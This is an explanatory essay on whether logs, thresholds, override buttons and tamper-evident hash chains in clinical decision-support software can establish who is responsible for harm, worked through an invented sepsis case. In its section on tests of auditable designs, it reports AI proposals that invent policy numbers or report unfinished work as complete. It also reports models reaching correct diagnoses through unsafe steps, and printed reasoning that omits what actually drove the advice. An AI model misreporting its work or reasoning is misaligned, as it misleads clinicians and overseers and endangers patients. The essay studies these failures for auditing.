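# Traceability and Feedback Loops in Clinical Decision-Support Software: Can They Show Who Was Responsible?

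## Clinical decision support and what it means to hold someone accountable

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Examples include a warning that two prescribed drugs interact badly and a score for how likely a patient is to deteriorate overnight. Academic researchers developed the first systems in the 1970s, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), and developers have since built the software into electronic health records and the screens where doctors order drugs and tests. The United States government certifies a health record system only if it includes decision support, as *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* (2025) notes.

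Clinical decision-support software increasingly uses AI. When a patient is harmed after the software influenced a decision, someone should be able to answer for it, and designers and regulators rely heavily on records for this. They log what the software displayed and what the clinician did, fix alert thresholds in advance, and provide buttons for rejecting advice and channels for reporting faults. Whether such a record can show who was responsible depends largely on which meaning of "responsible" is intended, and the word has several that are easy to confuse.

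### Rules, scores and written advice

In early 2025 most decision support still followed rules that people had written. For example, an expert group agrees that a penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin, and a programmer turns this into an if-then statement. When a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with the allergy on file, a warning appears. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* (2025) lists drug-interaction flags, allergy checks and antibiotic guidelines as typical uses. A rule is only as good as the expertise behind it, but anyone can read it afterwards and see why the warning appeared. Because rules use little information about the patient's situation, the alerts are often unspecific or badly timed.

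To build a predictive score, a developer collects the records of past patients, including their outcomes, and fits a model that identifies the combinations of measurements that tended to precede a bad outcome. The model then turns a new patient's current measurements into a score. Someone also has to choose an alert threshold, the score at or above which the software notifies a clinician, and that choice is separate from the model. Scores depend on the quality and completeness of the input data, and *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* reports that models for outcomes such as sepsis have often performed poorly when researchers tested them on patients from elsewhere.

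The newest kind of decision-support software uses language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that write answers to typed questions. They can work from a doctor's free-text notes, which older rule-based systems could not, and can summarise a long record or propose a list of possible diagnoses. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) warns that a plausible suggestion can sway a clinician's judgement if it comes without enough context. Uptake has been very fast. OpenEvidence, a question-answering service for clinicians, grew from 355 active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a study in the medical journal JAMA, reported in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* (2026). Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data. About 70% of surgeons' queries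 concerned non-surgical topics, which means many users are asking about subjects outside their own field, where they are less likely to spot a mistake. An answer from such a service counts as clinical decision support once the question includes details about a particular patient.

What the software does also affects how closely regulators look at it. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a clinician's judgement without replacing it, and let the clinician independently review the basis for the recommendation. Officials of the US Food and Drug Administration discussed examples at a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The agency does not intend to enforce device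 rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does regulate the same program if the prediction covers the next 24 hours, because the clinician then lacks the time to consider the basis for it. It also regulates sepsis alarms as devices, partly for the same reason. The officials connected this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough checking, which they said increases in urgent situations.

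### Developer, hospital and clinician

Each output involves a developer, a hospital and a clinician. The developer is the company or team that builds and updates the software. It picks the training data, tests the model and designs what appears on the screen. "Hospital" here means any care organisation that buys, configures and runs the software, which EU law calls the deployer. It chooses the product, connects it to its own records, and often sets the thresholds and decides who receives the alerts. The clinician reads the output and acts on it or doesn't. Some large hospitals build their own models, which makes them developers too.

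OpenEvidence is an example of how several parties contribute to a single answer. Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, announced in March 2026 that it would make the service available inside its patient records to doctors, nurses and pharmacists, as Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reported. A nurse gets an answer there because the company built the software, the hospital placed it in the record, and the nurse asked a question. In its legal notice, quoted in Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), the company states that the service is not meant to replace professional judgement. This is the developer's view of who makes the decision, which the patient never agreed to.

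*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the phrase "accountability vacuum" for cases where laws may well apply, but nobody has clearly assigned the work of validating, monitoring and correcting the system, or the work has been formally assigned but is not done.

### The sepsis case

An invented case brings the three parties together. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it calls for fast treatment, usually with antibiotics. A hospital runs a predictive score for sepsis that goes from 0 to 100. The alert threshold used to be 50. After complaints about false alarms, the hospital raised it to 60. Then, one night, this happens:

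| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A patient scores 57. No alert fires. |
| 05:00 | The score is 64 and an alert fires. A nurse closes it and picks "not clinically indicated" from a menu of reasons. |
| 09:00 | Antibiotics start. |
| Later | The patient dies. |

The system logs every step.

Under the old threshold, the 02:00 score would have set off an alert three hours before the one the nurse closed, and seven hours before the antibiotics. Under the new threshold, the software did what the hospital had configured it to do. The nurse's click was an override, a clinician's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation in one case, and the menu offered it as a normal option. The developer can point out that the score crossed the threshold four hours before treatment began. Nobody hid anything and no entry is missing, so if a good record can settle who was responsible, it should be able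 to do so here.

### Accountability and its relatives

Much of the recent writing on accountability for algorithms takes its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what he or she did. The forum, which can be a single person, a court or an agency, can question and judge that account, and the judgement can have consequences for the actor. The consequences may be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose a failing that only a parliament can act on. In Bovens's view, if no consequences are possible, the actor is only supplying information and is not being held accountable.

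The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens traces it to 1085, when William I required the landholders of England to render a count of what they possessed. The modern meaning is very different, and Bovens states that transparency alone is not accountability, since a person or organisation can be fully open without any particular forum examining what it disclosed. A complete sepsis log would be transparent but would not provide accountability if nobody with authority read it.

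After the patient's death, a professional disciplinary body could call the nurse, a court could hear a claim against the hospital, and a device regulator could question the developer. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes: these forums want different information and apply different standards, so they may well reach different judgements about the same night. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) applied his definition of accountability to machine learning. They read it as leaving four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. They also point out that the accountable party need not have caused the harm. A company officer may have to answer because of rank, or because nobody else can explain.

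Causal responsibility is a weaker idea. Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped bring it about, and the usual test is whether it was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that someone who passes this test is only one causal factor among many, and that singling that person out as *the* cause takes a further judgement, often about what we had a right to expect of them. If an earlier alert would have saved the patient, and the hospital would have left the threshold at 50 had the staff not complained about false alarms, then their complaints are a but-for cause of the death, though hardly anyone would blame them for complaining.

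On the standard view that Thompson sets out, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake is therefore not excused if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The managers who approved the threshold of 60 could not have foreseen this patient's case, but they could have known that a higher threshold would prevent or delay alerts for some patients with sepsis.

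Bovens treats professional accountability as one form of accountability, in which the profession itself is the forum. In his medical example, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish, after an error, how far the individual physician's performance met professional standards. Such a tribunal examines individual members of its profession, so a nursing tribunal could examine the 05:00 override closely but would have no authority over the company that designed the menu.

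Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people frequently conflate it with responsibility, and that focusing only on who must pay leaves out much of what matters, including whether anyone has to give an explanation. Liability and responsibility can each exist without the other. The hospital's insurer might settle with the family while nobody explains why the threshold moved, or a tribunal might discipline the nurse while the family receives nothing.

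### Many hands, and perhaps none

When many people contribute in many ways to what an organisation does, it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. In an oil spill, one of his examples, an executive may have contributed less than the managers and workers on the rig, but may still deserve to count as one of the main causes if he neglected his duties. Even after investigators give each person a fair share of the blame, the shares can add up to less than the damage.

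Courts often avoid the difficulty by holding the organisation to account as a single body, so they don't have to work out which official did what. Thompson accepts this but objects to stopping there, because if only the organisation is held to account, everyone inside it is equally guilty or equally excused. He would also appoint named overseers in advance to find and fix faults in how the organisation works, so that a known person is responsible for at least one failure.

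The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues revisit her analysis and find that machine learning has made the problem worse. One team defines the task, another picks the data, others train and compare models, and any of them may build on a general-purpose model trained by another company. Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: treating "bugs" as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. The excuse about bugs has become more respectable since then. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer classifier with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers can call any single wrong answer an expected error. A developer could describe the 57 at 02:00 in the same way. Still, Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harms through layers of reused models is a technical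 challenge people can address, which is some encouragement for those who rely on records.

The problem of many hands is that too many people are candidates for responsibility, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that with learning machines there may be no candidate at all. He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies how the machine will behave. But if a machine changes its own rules while in use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either of them.

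One of Matthias's examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false positives to make missed cancers very unlikely. He concludes that the programmer does not deserve blame when the system wrongly reports cancer in a healthy patient, because the programmer did the best anyone could, as long as the system's limitations were clear beforehand.

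The example seems to prove less than Matthias wants. Someone decided that false positives were better than missed cancers, and that person could explain and defend the decision to a forum, whether or not the choice deserves blame. The hospital in the sepsis case faced the same kind of trade-off and made the opposite choice, accepting more missed or late alerts in return for fewer false alarms. Matthias is more convincing about the model's internal workings. If the sepsis score comes from a neural network, nobody can look up why this patient scored 57 and not 61, as they could if the score came from a rule. He also considers having a human expert check each diagnosis, but rejects the idea because the cancer system was meant for places without experts. That objection does not apply to clinical decision support, where the output by definition goes to a clinician, although how much the clinician's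 check is worth remains an open question.

### From a record to someone who answers

Logs, thresholds and override buttons are supposed to make a system traceable. Traceability is the property of a system that lets others reconstruct how an outcome came about and link each step to whoever took it. The hope is that traceability shrinks the problem of many hands to a matter of looking things up. Written out in full, the reasoning goes as follows:

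1. A good record shows who decided what, and on what information.
2. From that record one can tell whose decision caused the harm.
3. The party whose decision caused the harm, and who could have known and acted otherwise, should answer for it.

Therefore traceable design assigns accountability.

This is a respectable argument. Its last premise is close to the standard view of moral responsibility that Thompson defends, which requires causation, knowledge and choice. The order of the steps also resembles what forums do in practice. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, judging conduct against a standard, and having the capability to sanction. The three premises don't cover the capability to sanction. On Bovens's definition, a person is accountable only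 when some forum can demand an answer and attach consequences to it, so the argument shows at most that the design identifies who ought to answer. An institution must still hold that person to account.

Even the weaker conclusion needs all three premises, and the sepsis case gives reason to doubt each of them. The log contains the two scores, the override and the new threshold, but "not clinically indicated" is a menu item, and an investigator may learn very little from it about what the nurse knew at 05:00. The managers who raised the threshold could have known the risk in general, but they also had a reason for accepting it. The premise about causation refers to one decision, but the case involves at least two. If the threshold had stayed at 50, the nurse might have closed an alert at 02:00 as well, and the antibiotics might not have started any earlier.

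## What a record must contain for a decision to be traceable

The argument's first premise is that a good record shows who decided what, and on what information. A list of events is not enough to show this. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents from around the world use the word "traceability" and what they require of software. On Kroll's account, people must be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, and the answers should explain why it behaves as it does. For the sepsis score, the log of what the software did at 02:00 would have to connect to records of how the developer built the model and how the hospital configured it, including the decisions people made in doing so.

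Engineering standards define traceability more narrowly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines it as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between two or more items, such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. The paper also quotes a security rule from the US standards agency NIST that is closer to the concern with accountability. Under that rule, an action must be traceable to the person or organisation on whose behalf the software took it. The paper adds that such a record does not show whether the reasons were good. A reviewer of the sepsis case might follow the links from the missing alert to the threshold of 60, and then to the managers who approved it, but would still have to decide whether 60 was reasonable.

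Traceability is often discussed alongside related properties such as transparency, but a system can have one without the others. Transparency concerns who can see information. If the hospital published the sepsis model's code and test results but kept no log, anyone could study the model, but nobody could tell which threshold applied on the night in question. If it kept a complete log that only its lawyers could open, the decision would be traceable but the system would not be transparent.

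Explainability is about why a particular input produced a particular output. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tests each genetic variant against a fixed list of rules and sorts it by the first rule that applies. From a reference dataset of 5.6 million variants, one set of rules selected 55. A condensed trace for one of the 55 lists thirteen rules that did not apply and the fourteenth, which did. The trace fully explains the result, but one of the rules rejects any variant with a frequency of 1% or more in a population database, and the trace has no column for who chose 1%. For the sepsis score, by contrast, there may well be no explanation of the 57 but good records that link the threshold to the people who set it.

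*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) describes data provenance as records of how people collected the data and how they used and altered it at each later stage. These records could show which hospitals supplied the sepsis model's training data and how the developer filled in missing values, but they would contain nothing about the nurse who closed the alert.

Auditability is the concept closest to traceability, but it also requires verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of actions by themselves, as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify what the agent decided and did. A ward spreadsheet might describe the night of the sepsis case correctly, but an investigator cannot check this if any member of staff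 could have edited the spreadsheet since.

### One decision, field by field

A decision record is everything kept about one AI-influenced decision. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a common format for such records, called MedLog, with nine core fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. Its developers applied it in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, one of which was a score for deterioration in intensive care. The sepsis case needs much the same information, plus an explicit field for what appeared on the screen. With some invented detail filled in, its record could look like this:

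| Field | 02:00 | 05:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data as the model saw them | Vital signs from 01:45, blood results from 22:00 | Vital signs from 04:50, blood results from 22:00 |
| Model and configuration | Version 4.1, threshold 60 | Version 4.1, threshold 60 |
| Output and uncertainty | 57 (range 49 to 65) | 64 (range 56 to 72) |
| What the screen displayed | No alert; score visible only inside the chart | Alert with the score and a menu of reasons for closing it |
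| Who saw it, and when | No log-in to the chart | Night nurse, 05:00 |
| What they did | Nothing | Closed the alert at 05:01 with "not clinically indicated" |
| What followed | Next alert at 05:00 | Antibiotics at 09:00; the patient later died |

The record must hold the patient's data as they stood at the time of the decision, because results are added to the chart afterwards. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 01:30 and the laboratory reports the result at 02:20. A doctor who reads the chart a week later finds the result filed under 01:30 and may conclude that the software ignored it, although the software ran before the result arrived. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for supervising software that arranges discharges and referrals. The system saves a fixed snapshot of the patient's data before the software proposes anything, so that reviewers can later judge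 the proposal against the data the system had at the time.

For a predictive score, the configuration may be little more than a version number and a threshold, but a language model needs a longer entry. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) include the standing instructions given to the model, the settings that control how varied its answers are, and the sources it can search. In their hypothetical example, an assistant drafts visit notes for doctors, and some months after its introduction the patient safety office notices that follow-up of abnormal test results has often been late. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the office needs to know which version and instructions were active at each visit, and how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current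 deployments these facts are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

The uncertainty ranges in the third row both include 60, so the two estimates were much more alike than silence at 02:00 and an alarm at 05:00 would suggest. The 02:00 entry exists only because the system logs scores that don't set off an alert. If it logged only alerts, the record would begin at 05:00 and the nurse would be the first person in it. Storage limits can have a similar effect. MedLog keeps its records small partly by sampling according to risk, and a hospital that classed every score below the threshold as low-risk might discard the 02:00 entry.

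The nurse may not see the score as the model computed it, because the health record system may round it, colour it or put it behind a tab. The system's supplier can also change the layout without changing the model. The record therefore needs either an image of the screen or the version of the layout together with the data that filled it. A log-in identifies only an account, and on a busy ward somebody other than the account holder may be at the workstation.

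*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, where software logs events automatically, from active record-keeping, where a person supplies what the software cannot observe, such as the reason for an action. The menu at 05:00 reduces active record-keeping to one click, which may not reflect a real judgement.

The last row is the hardest to fill because outcomes arrive days later and often in other systems. It also produced the most interesting results in the MedLog deployments. Linked records showed two patterns that would not have been visible in a log ending at the model's output. Laboratory testing increased after deterioration alerts in intensive care, and a model for predicting whether patients would keep their appointments performed worse during severe weather.

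### The record behind the settings

Even if every entry in the table were accurate, an investigator would not know why the threshold was 60. The event log contains the number, and perhaps when it was changed and from which account. It does not contain the complaints about false alarms, the managers' discussion of them, or any estimate of how many patients with sepsis would get a later alert because of the change. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records from a system, which cover how it ran, and records about it, which cover how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. Kroll's definition requires both types, which here are the event log and the design record.

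Design decisions are usually recorded, but in minutes and email threads that are hard to match to a particular night. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording them in the same time-stamped trail as the technical events. Their format has entries for approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements such as "the evaluation is complete". Each entry records who owns the decision, the reason for it, the models or deployments it covers, and the conditions that apply, with a link to the evidence. An entry for the sepsis threshold would list the managers who approved 60, give the complaints as their reason, and link to the estimate of delayed alerts. If there was no estimate, the empty field would suggest that the managers accepted a risk without measuring it. The menu of reasons also needs an entry, because someone decided that a single click should be enough to dismiss a sepsis alert.

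It matters a great deal that people write these entries when they make the decision, because after a death the managers could produce a careful justification for 60 that none of them had in mind when they chose it.

The design record is also split between organisations. The developer holds the validation results and the hospital holds the threshold decision, and neither may want to give its files to the other. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each party publish a signed reference to an entry, with a digital fingerprint of the document behind it, and keep the document itself private. A court or regulator that later obtains the document can use the fingerprint to check that it has not changed since the reference was published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly divides the work of logging for AI agents between developers, who build the logging,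 and the organisations that deploy the agents, which adapt it to their setting and protect the logs.

To demonstrate their proposal for language models, Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program library and showed that engineers can attach it to model training and to a running service with a few lines of code. They have not yet tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with it, which they list as future work. They also state that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not whether one event caused another.

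### How a hash chain makes tampering visible

A hospital facing a lawsuit has a reason to change its records, so an investigator needs some assurance that they haven't been altered. The usual method is a hash chain. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use, produces 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

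In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry covers the entry's own content and the fingerprint of the entry before it. In symbols, *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting word. Here is the sepsis night as a chain, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
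|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00, score 57, no alert | START | 7c1e |
| 2 | 05:00, score 64, alert | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | 05:01, alert closed, "not clinically indicated" | b940 | 2fd8 |
| 4 | 09:00, antibiotics started | 2fd8 | e65a |

Suppose someone later changes the 57 to 47 to make the silence at 02:00 look more reasonable. An auditor who recalculates the first fingerprint no longer gets 7c1e, so the check fails at entry 1. If the forger replaces 7c1e with the new value, the check fails at entry 2, which still contains the old one. Correcting entry 2 changes its fingerprint, so the check then fails at entry 3, and so on to the end. Deleting an entry from the middle also makes the check fail, because without entry 3, for example, entry 4 refers to a fingerprint that no longer exists.

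Keeping and checking such a record takes little computing time. When Wu and colleagues tested a chain of 100,000 entries, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds and checking the whole chain took about two thirds of a second.

Because fingerprints are quick to compute, a forger with full control of the storage can also recalculate every one from the altered entry onwards, about as quickly as an auditor can check them. The resulting chain is consistent but records a false history. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. In their design, the software signs each entry with a secret key, storage allows writing only once, an oversight body has its own read-only copy, and the hospital regularly publishes the latest fingerprint to an outside witness. If the sepsis hospital had sent the fingerprint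 e65a to an outsider at noon, any rewritten version of the night would end in a different value. Entries made after the last publication lack this protection until the next one.

Fingerprints don't help if an entry was false from the start. If the nurse picked "not clinically indicated" because it was at the top of the menu, the chain will show that the nurse picked it, but not why. Keeping the record may also influence what people enter. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed on them for accountability. Staff who expect a disciplinary panel to read their entries have a motive to choose the safest-sounding reason.

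Events that nobody logged are missing from the chain just as undetectably. If the nurse phoned the on-call doctor at 05:05 and the doctor advised waiting, the record may not mention the doctor at all. ClinGuard closes part of this gap by not authorising any action it cannot log. That is sensible for a referral letter, which can wait, but if the same rule applied to a sepsis alarm, a logging fault would silence the alarm.

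### What tests of auditable designs have found

ClinGuard keeps the most elaborate record of the 2026 designs, although it supervises coordination tasks, such as placing a patient in a nursing facility, and gives no clinical advice. A language model proposes each step, and a separate program with fixed rules approves it, returns it for revision, or blocks it and passes it to a person. The decision record holds the evidence consulted, the versions of the rules that applied, the options rejected and the reasons for rejecting them. Wu and colleagues tested the checking program by deliberately damaging proposals in five ways, such as inventing a policy number or reporting half-finished work as complete. The program caught 91.1% of 1,000 damaged proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real hospital records.

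With the synthetic patients, the program caught almost every fault of four types but only 56.5% of missing documents. That figure was low because the undamaged proposals also lacked required documents, so the same check flagged both versions, and the test counted a catch only when the two results differed. No proposal in the tests reached approval, so the tests show little about how the program treats sound proposals. The researchers also derived the faults from the program's own rules, and real errors may be of other types. They ran all the tests on stored data and plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals.

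A log can also be judged by whether it shows where a diagnosis went wrong. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, which breaks a diagnosis into multiple-choice and yes/no questions and never writes out its decisions as text. The model gives a probability for every option, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. For example, the system orders a test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The log holds each question, the patient data at that point, all the probabilities and the rule applied. On 546 past emergency admissions covering twelve diseases, the system was right 86.5% of the time. In one patient, the logged probability of a blood clot in the lungs rose from 0.45 after an abdominal scan to 0.96 after a chest scan.

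In the run that Bao and colleagues audited, the system made 71 errors. It had low confidence in 67 of them and flagged those for a clinician. In the other four it was confident, and each time the log recorded a jump in confidence at a single imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. The researchers then removed the report and repeated the diagnosis, which gave the correct answer in three of the four cases. This is stronger evidence than the log alone because it tests how the software behaves without the report. In the fourth case, the patient had pancreatitis, but the system had never ordered the blood test for it and adopted the ultrasound report's suggestion of an inflamed gallbladder. Adding the missing test result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the system's confidence enough to send the case to a clinician.

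The audit showed which input led to the software's error, but not who should have noticed, partly because the study used old records and no clinician was relying on the system at the time.

Both designs record intermediate steps, and there is good evidence that this is necessary. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed an audit procedure called ClinTraj and applied it to 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a teaching hospital in China, 96 from a US hospital database and 108 from a public benchmark. They replayed each case in stages, giving an AI system only the information available by each stage and requiring it to propose tests, treatments and next steps. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of 300 complete runs for the harm each proposal could have done.

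Among runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis, these shares had included at least one proposal with moderate or severe potential harm:

| Source of cases | Acceptable diagnosis reached through a potentially unsafe step |
|---|---|
| Chinese teaching hospital | 55.2% |
| US hospital database | 76.2% |
| Public benchmark | 39.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because data rules prevented the commercially hosted models from being used on the US records. GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercially hosted model with the best diagnoses, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe step.

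Nobody acted on these proposals, so the harm is hypothetical, and the reviewers often disagreed about it. In a pilot, ten of them rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI judge rated 50.0% of all decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical standard, so the exact percentages depend on whose standard applies. The general finding still seems robust, since it held on all three sources after senior physicians had settled the widest disagreements.

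The type of failure is the most important detail for record-keeping. The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action (42.0%). An omission produces no event, so a log of actions will not contain it. Reviewers can find it only if the record also includes the information the system had at each stage. Outcomes are also a poor guide to which decisions need review. If the sepsis patient had recovered, the last field would read "discharged" and probably nobody would have examined the 02:00 score.

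Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone corrects the software, using 150 errors. Simply telling the software to reconsider fixed the error 24.8% of the time, while explaining the problem fixed it 73.6% of the time. But within the next two stages, the software made a new, unrelated unsafe proposal after 30.2% of the corrections with an explanation, compared with 19.7% of those without one. If the record ended once the original mistake was fixed, many of these cases would look like successes.

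### The limits of replay

An investigator with a complete record may want to rerun the software, either on the same data to confirm the logged output or with a different input to see how the output would have changed. Some questions don't require this, such as whether a score of 57 from the sepsis model would have set off an alert at a threshold of 50. Software that follows written rules is easy to rerun if the hospital has kept the rules, but most other cases are harder.

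A decision can be hard to trace because the model behind it may no longer be available. Ojewale and colleagues note that suppliers may keep patching and retraining a model after a hospital starts using it. A hospital can store a copy of a small sepsis model if its contract allows, but it usually accesses a large commercial language model over the internet and never has a copy. Records should give the exact dated version of a hosted model, as Wu and colleagues did for their tests, but a hospital can no longer run that version once the supplier withdraws it.

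Outputs can also vary between runs, because language models typically choose their words partly at random. Bao and colleagues ran an older type of agent, which reasons in text, five times on each case. One version correctly diagnosed 9 of 18 patients with urinary tract infections on its worst run and 13 on its best. At least four patients therefore got a correct diagnosis on one run and a wrong one on another, from the same model and records. If an investigator reruns a disputed case and gets a sensible answer, that is weak evidence about the answer the clinician received.

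*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, recommends that developers keep the intermediate results of a model's calculation, or justify not keeping them, when its method is not deterministic and reproducibility matters. They can also examine whether it is enough to log the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Developers need to save the original output in any case, because a replay may not reproduce it.

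The decision record should include any reasoning the model printed with its advice, because the clinician read it and may have relied on it, but this text is not reliable evidence of how the model arrived at the advice. Many language models can print such reasoning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers of agents log it, including the plans an agent rejected. However, the model generates this text in the same way as its other text, and Bao and colleagues point out that it may omit the evidence on which the action depended. For example, a model might advise against antibiotics and cite a normal temperature, when its answer actually depended on the phrase "probably viral" in an old note. The method used on Decision2Care is a better test. An investigator would delete the old note, run the case again and see whether the advice changes.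 This requires the original model and outputs stable enough to compare, so once the supplier has retired the model, the investigator may have only the printed reasoning.

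## How an alert threshold divides responsibility

To judge whether the managers were wrong to raise the sepsis threshold from 50 to 60, an investigator has to count the people the change helped and the people it harmed. Even a complete record of one patient is not enough, because the threshold applies to every patient in the hospital.

### What the hospital gained and lost

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease who get an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease who don't. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for patients who have the disease. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) stress in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* that a model has no single value for any of these, because they all change with the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

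Suppose the hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and the score performs as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |
| True alerts | 40 | 30 |
| Patients with sepsis but no alert | 10 | 20 |
| False alerts | 190 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 24% |

With the higher threshold, staff receive 95 fewer false alarms, but 10 more patients with sepsis go without an alert. It is therefore the better choice only if a missed case is less than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes at the bedside, most people would probably consider a missed case of sepsis far worse than 9.5 false alarms. By this comparison the managers chose badly, although it assumes that staff respond to each alert equally well however many they receive.

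The same reasoning gives a rule for a single patient. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. An alert costs *F* if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence costs *M* if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is *pM*. The software should alert when silence has the higher expected cost, which is when

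*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The change affected 105 patients whose highest score was at least 50 but below 60, and 10 of them, or about 9.5%, had sepsis. The formula gives the same probability, 1/10.5, if a miss is as bad as 9.5 false alarms. Managers who think a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm should want an alert whenever the probability of sepsis is above 4.8%, so they should have left the threshold at 50.

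*M* is the difference an alert makes, because some patients die even if staff recognise the disease early. Wynants and colleagues show this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They assume severe illness or death in 95% of missed cancers, 15% of detected cancers, and 5% of patients who have an unnecessary operation. Detecting a cancer therefore lowers the risk of severe illness or death by 80 percentage points, and a false alarm raises it by 5, so the threshold should be 5/(80 + 5), or about 6%.

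The rule requires a probability, but many scores are not probabilities. A sepsis score of 57 does not mean a 57% chance of sepsis. Before using the rule, the hospital has to check what proportion of its past patients with similar scores developed sepsis.

### Why the number needs an owner

Statistical software can choose a threshold without anyone weighing the harms of different errors, for example by minimising their total number. For the ovarian tumour model, that threshold is 31%. But this method assumes that an unnecessary operation is as bad as a missed cancer, which hardly anyone believes. Moving from 6% to 31% would reduce the model's sensitivity from 98% to 88%. The data can be used to estimate the effects of each threshold, but they contain no information about how bad each kind of error is.

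The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008) gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, the managers who chose 60 acted as if a missed case of sepsis were less bad than 9.5 false alarms, even if none of them did the calculation.

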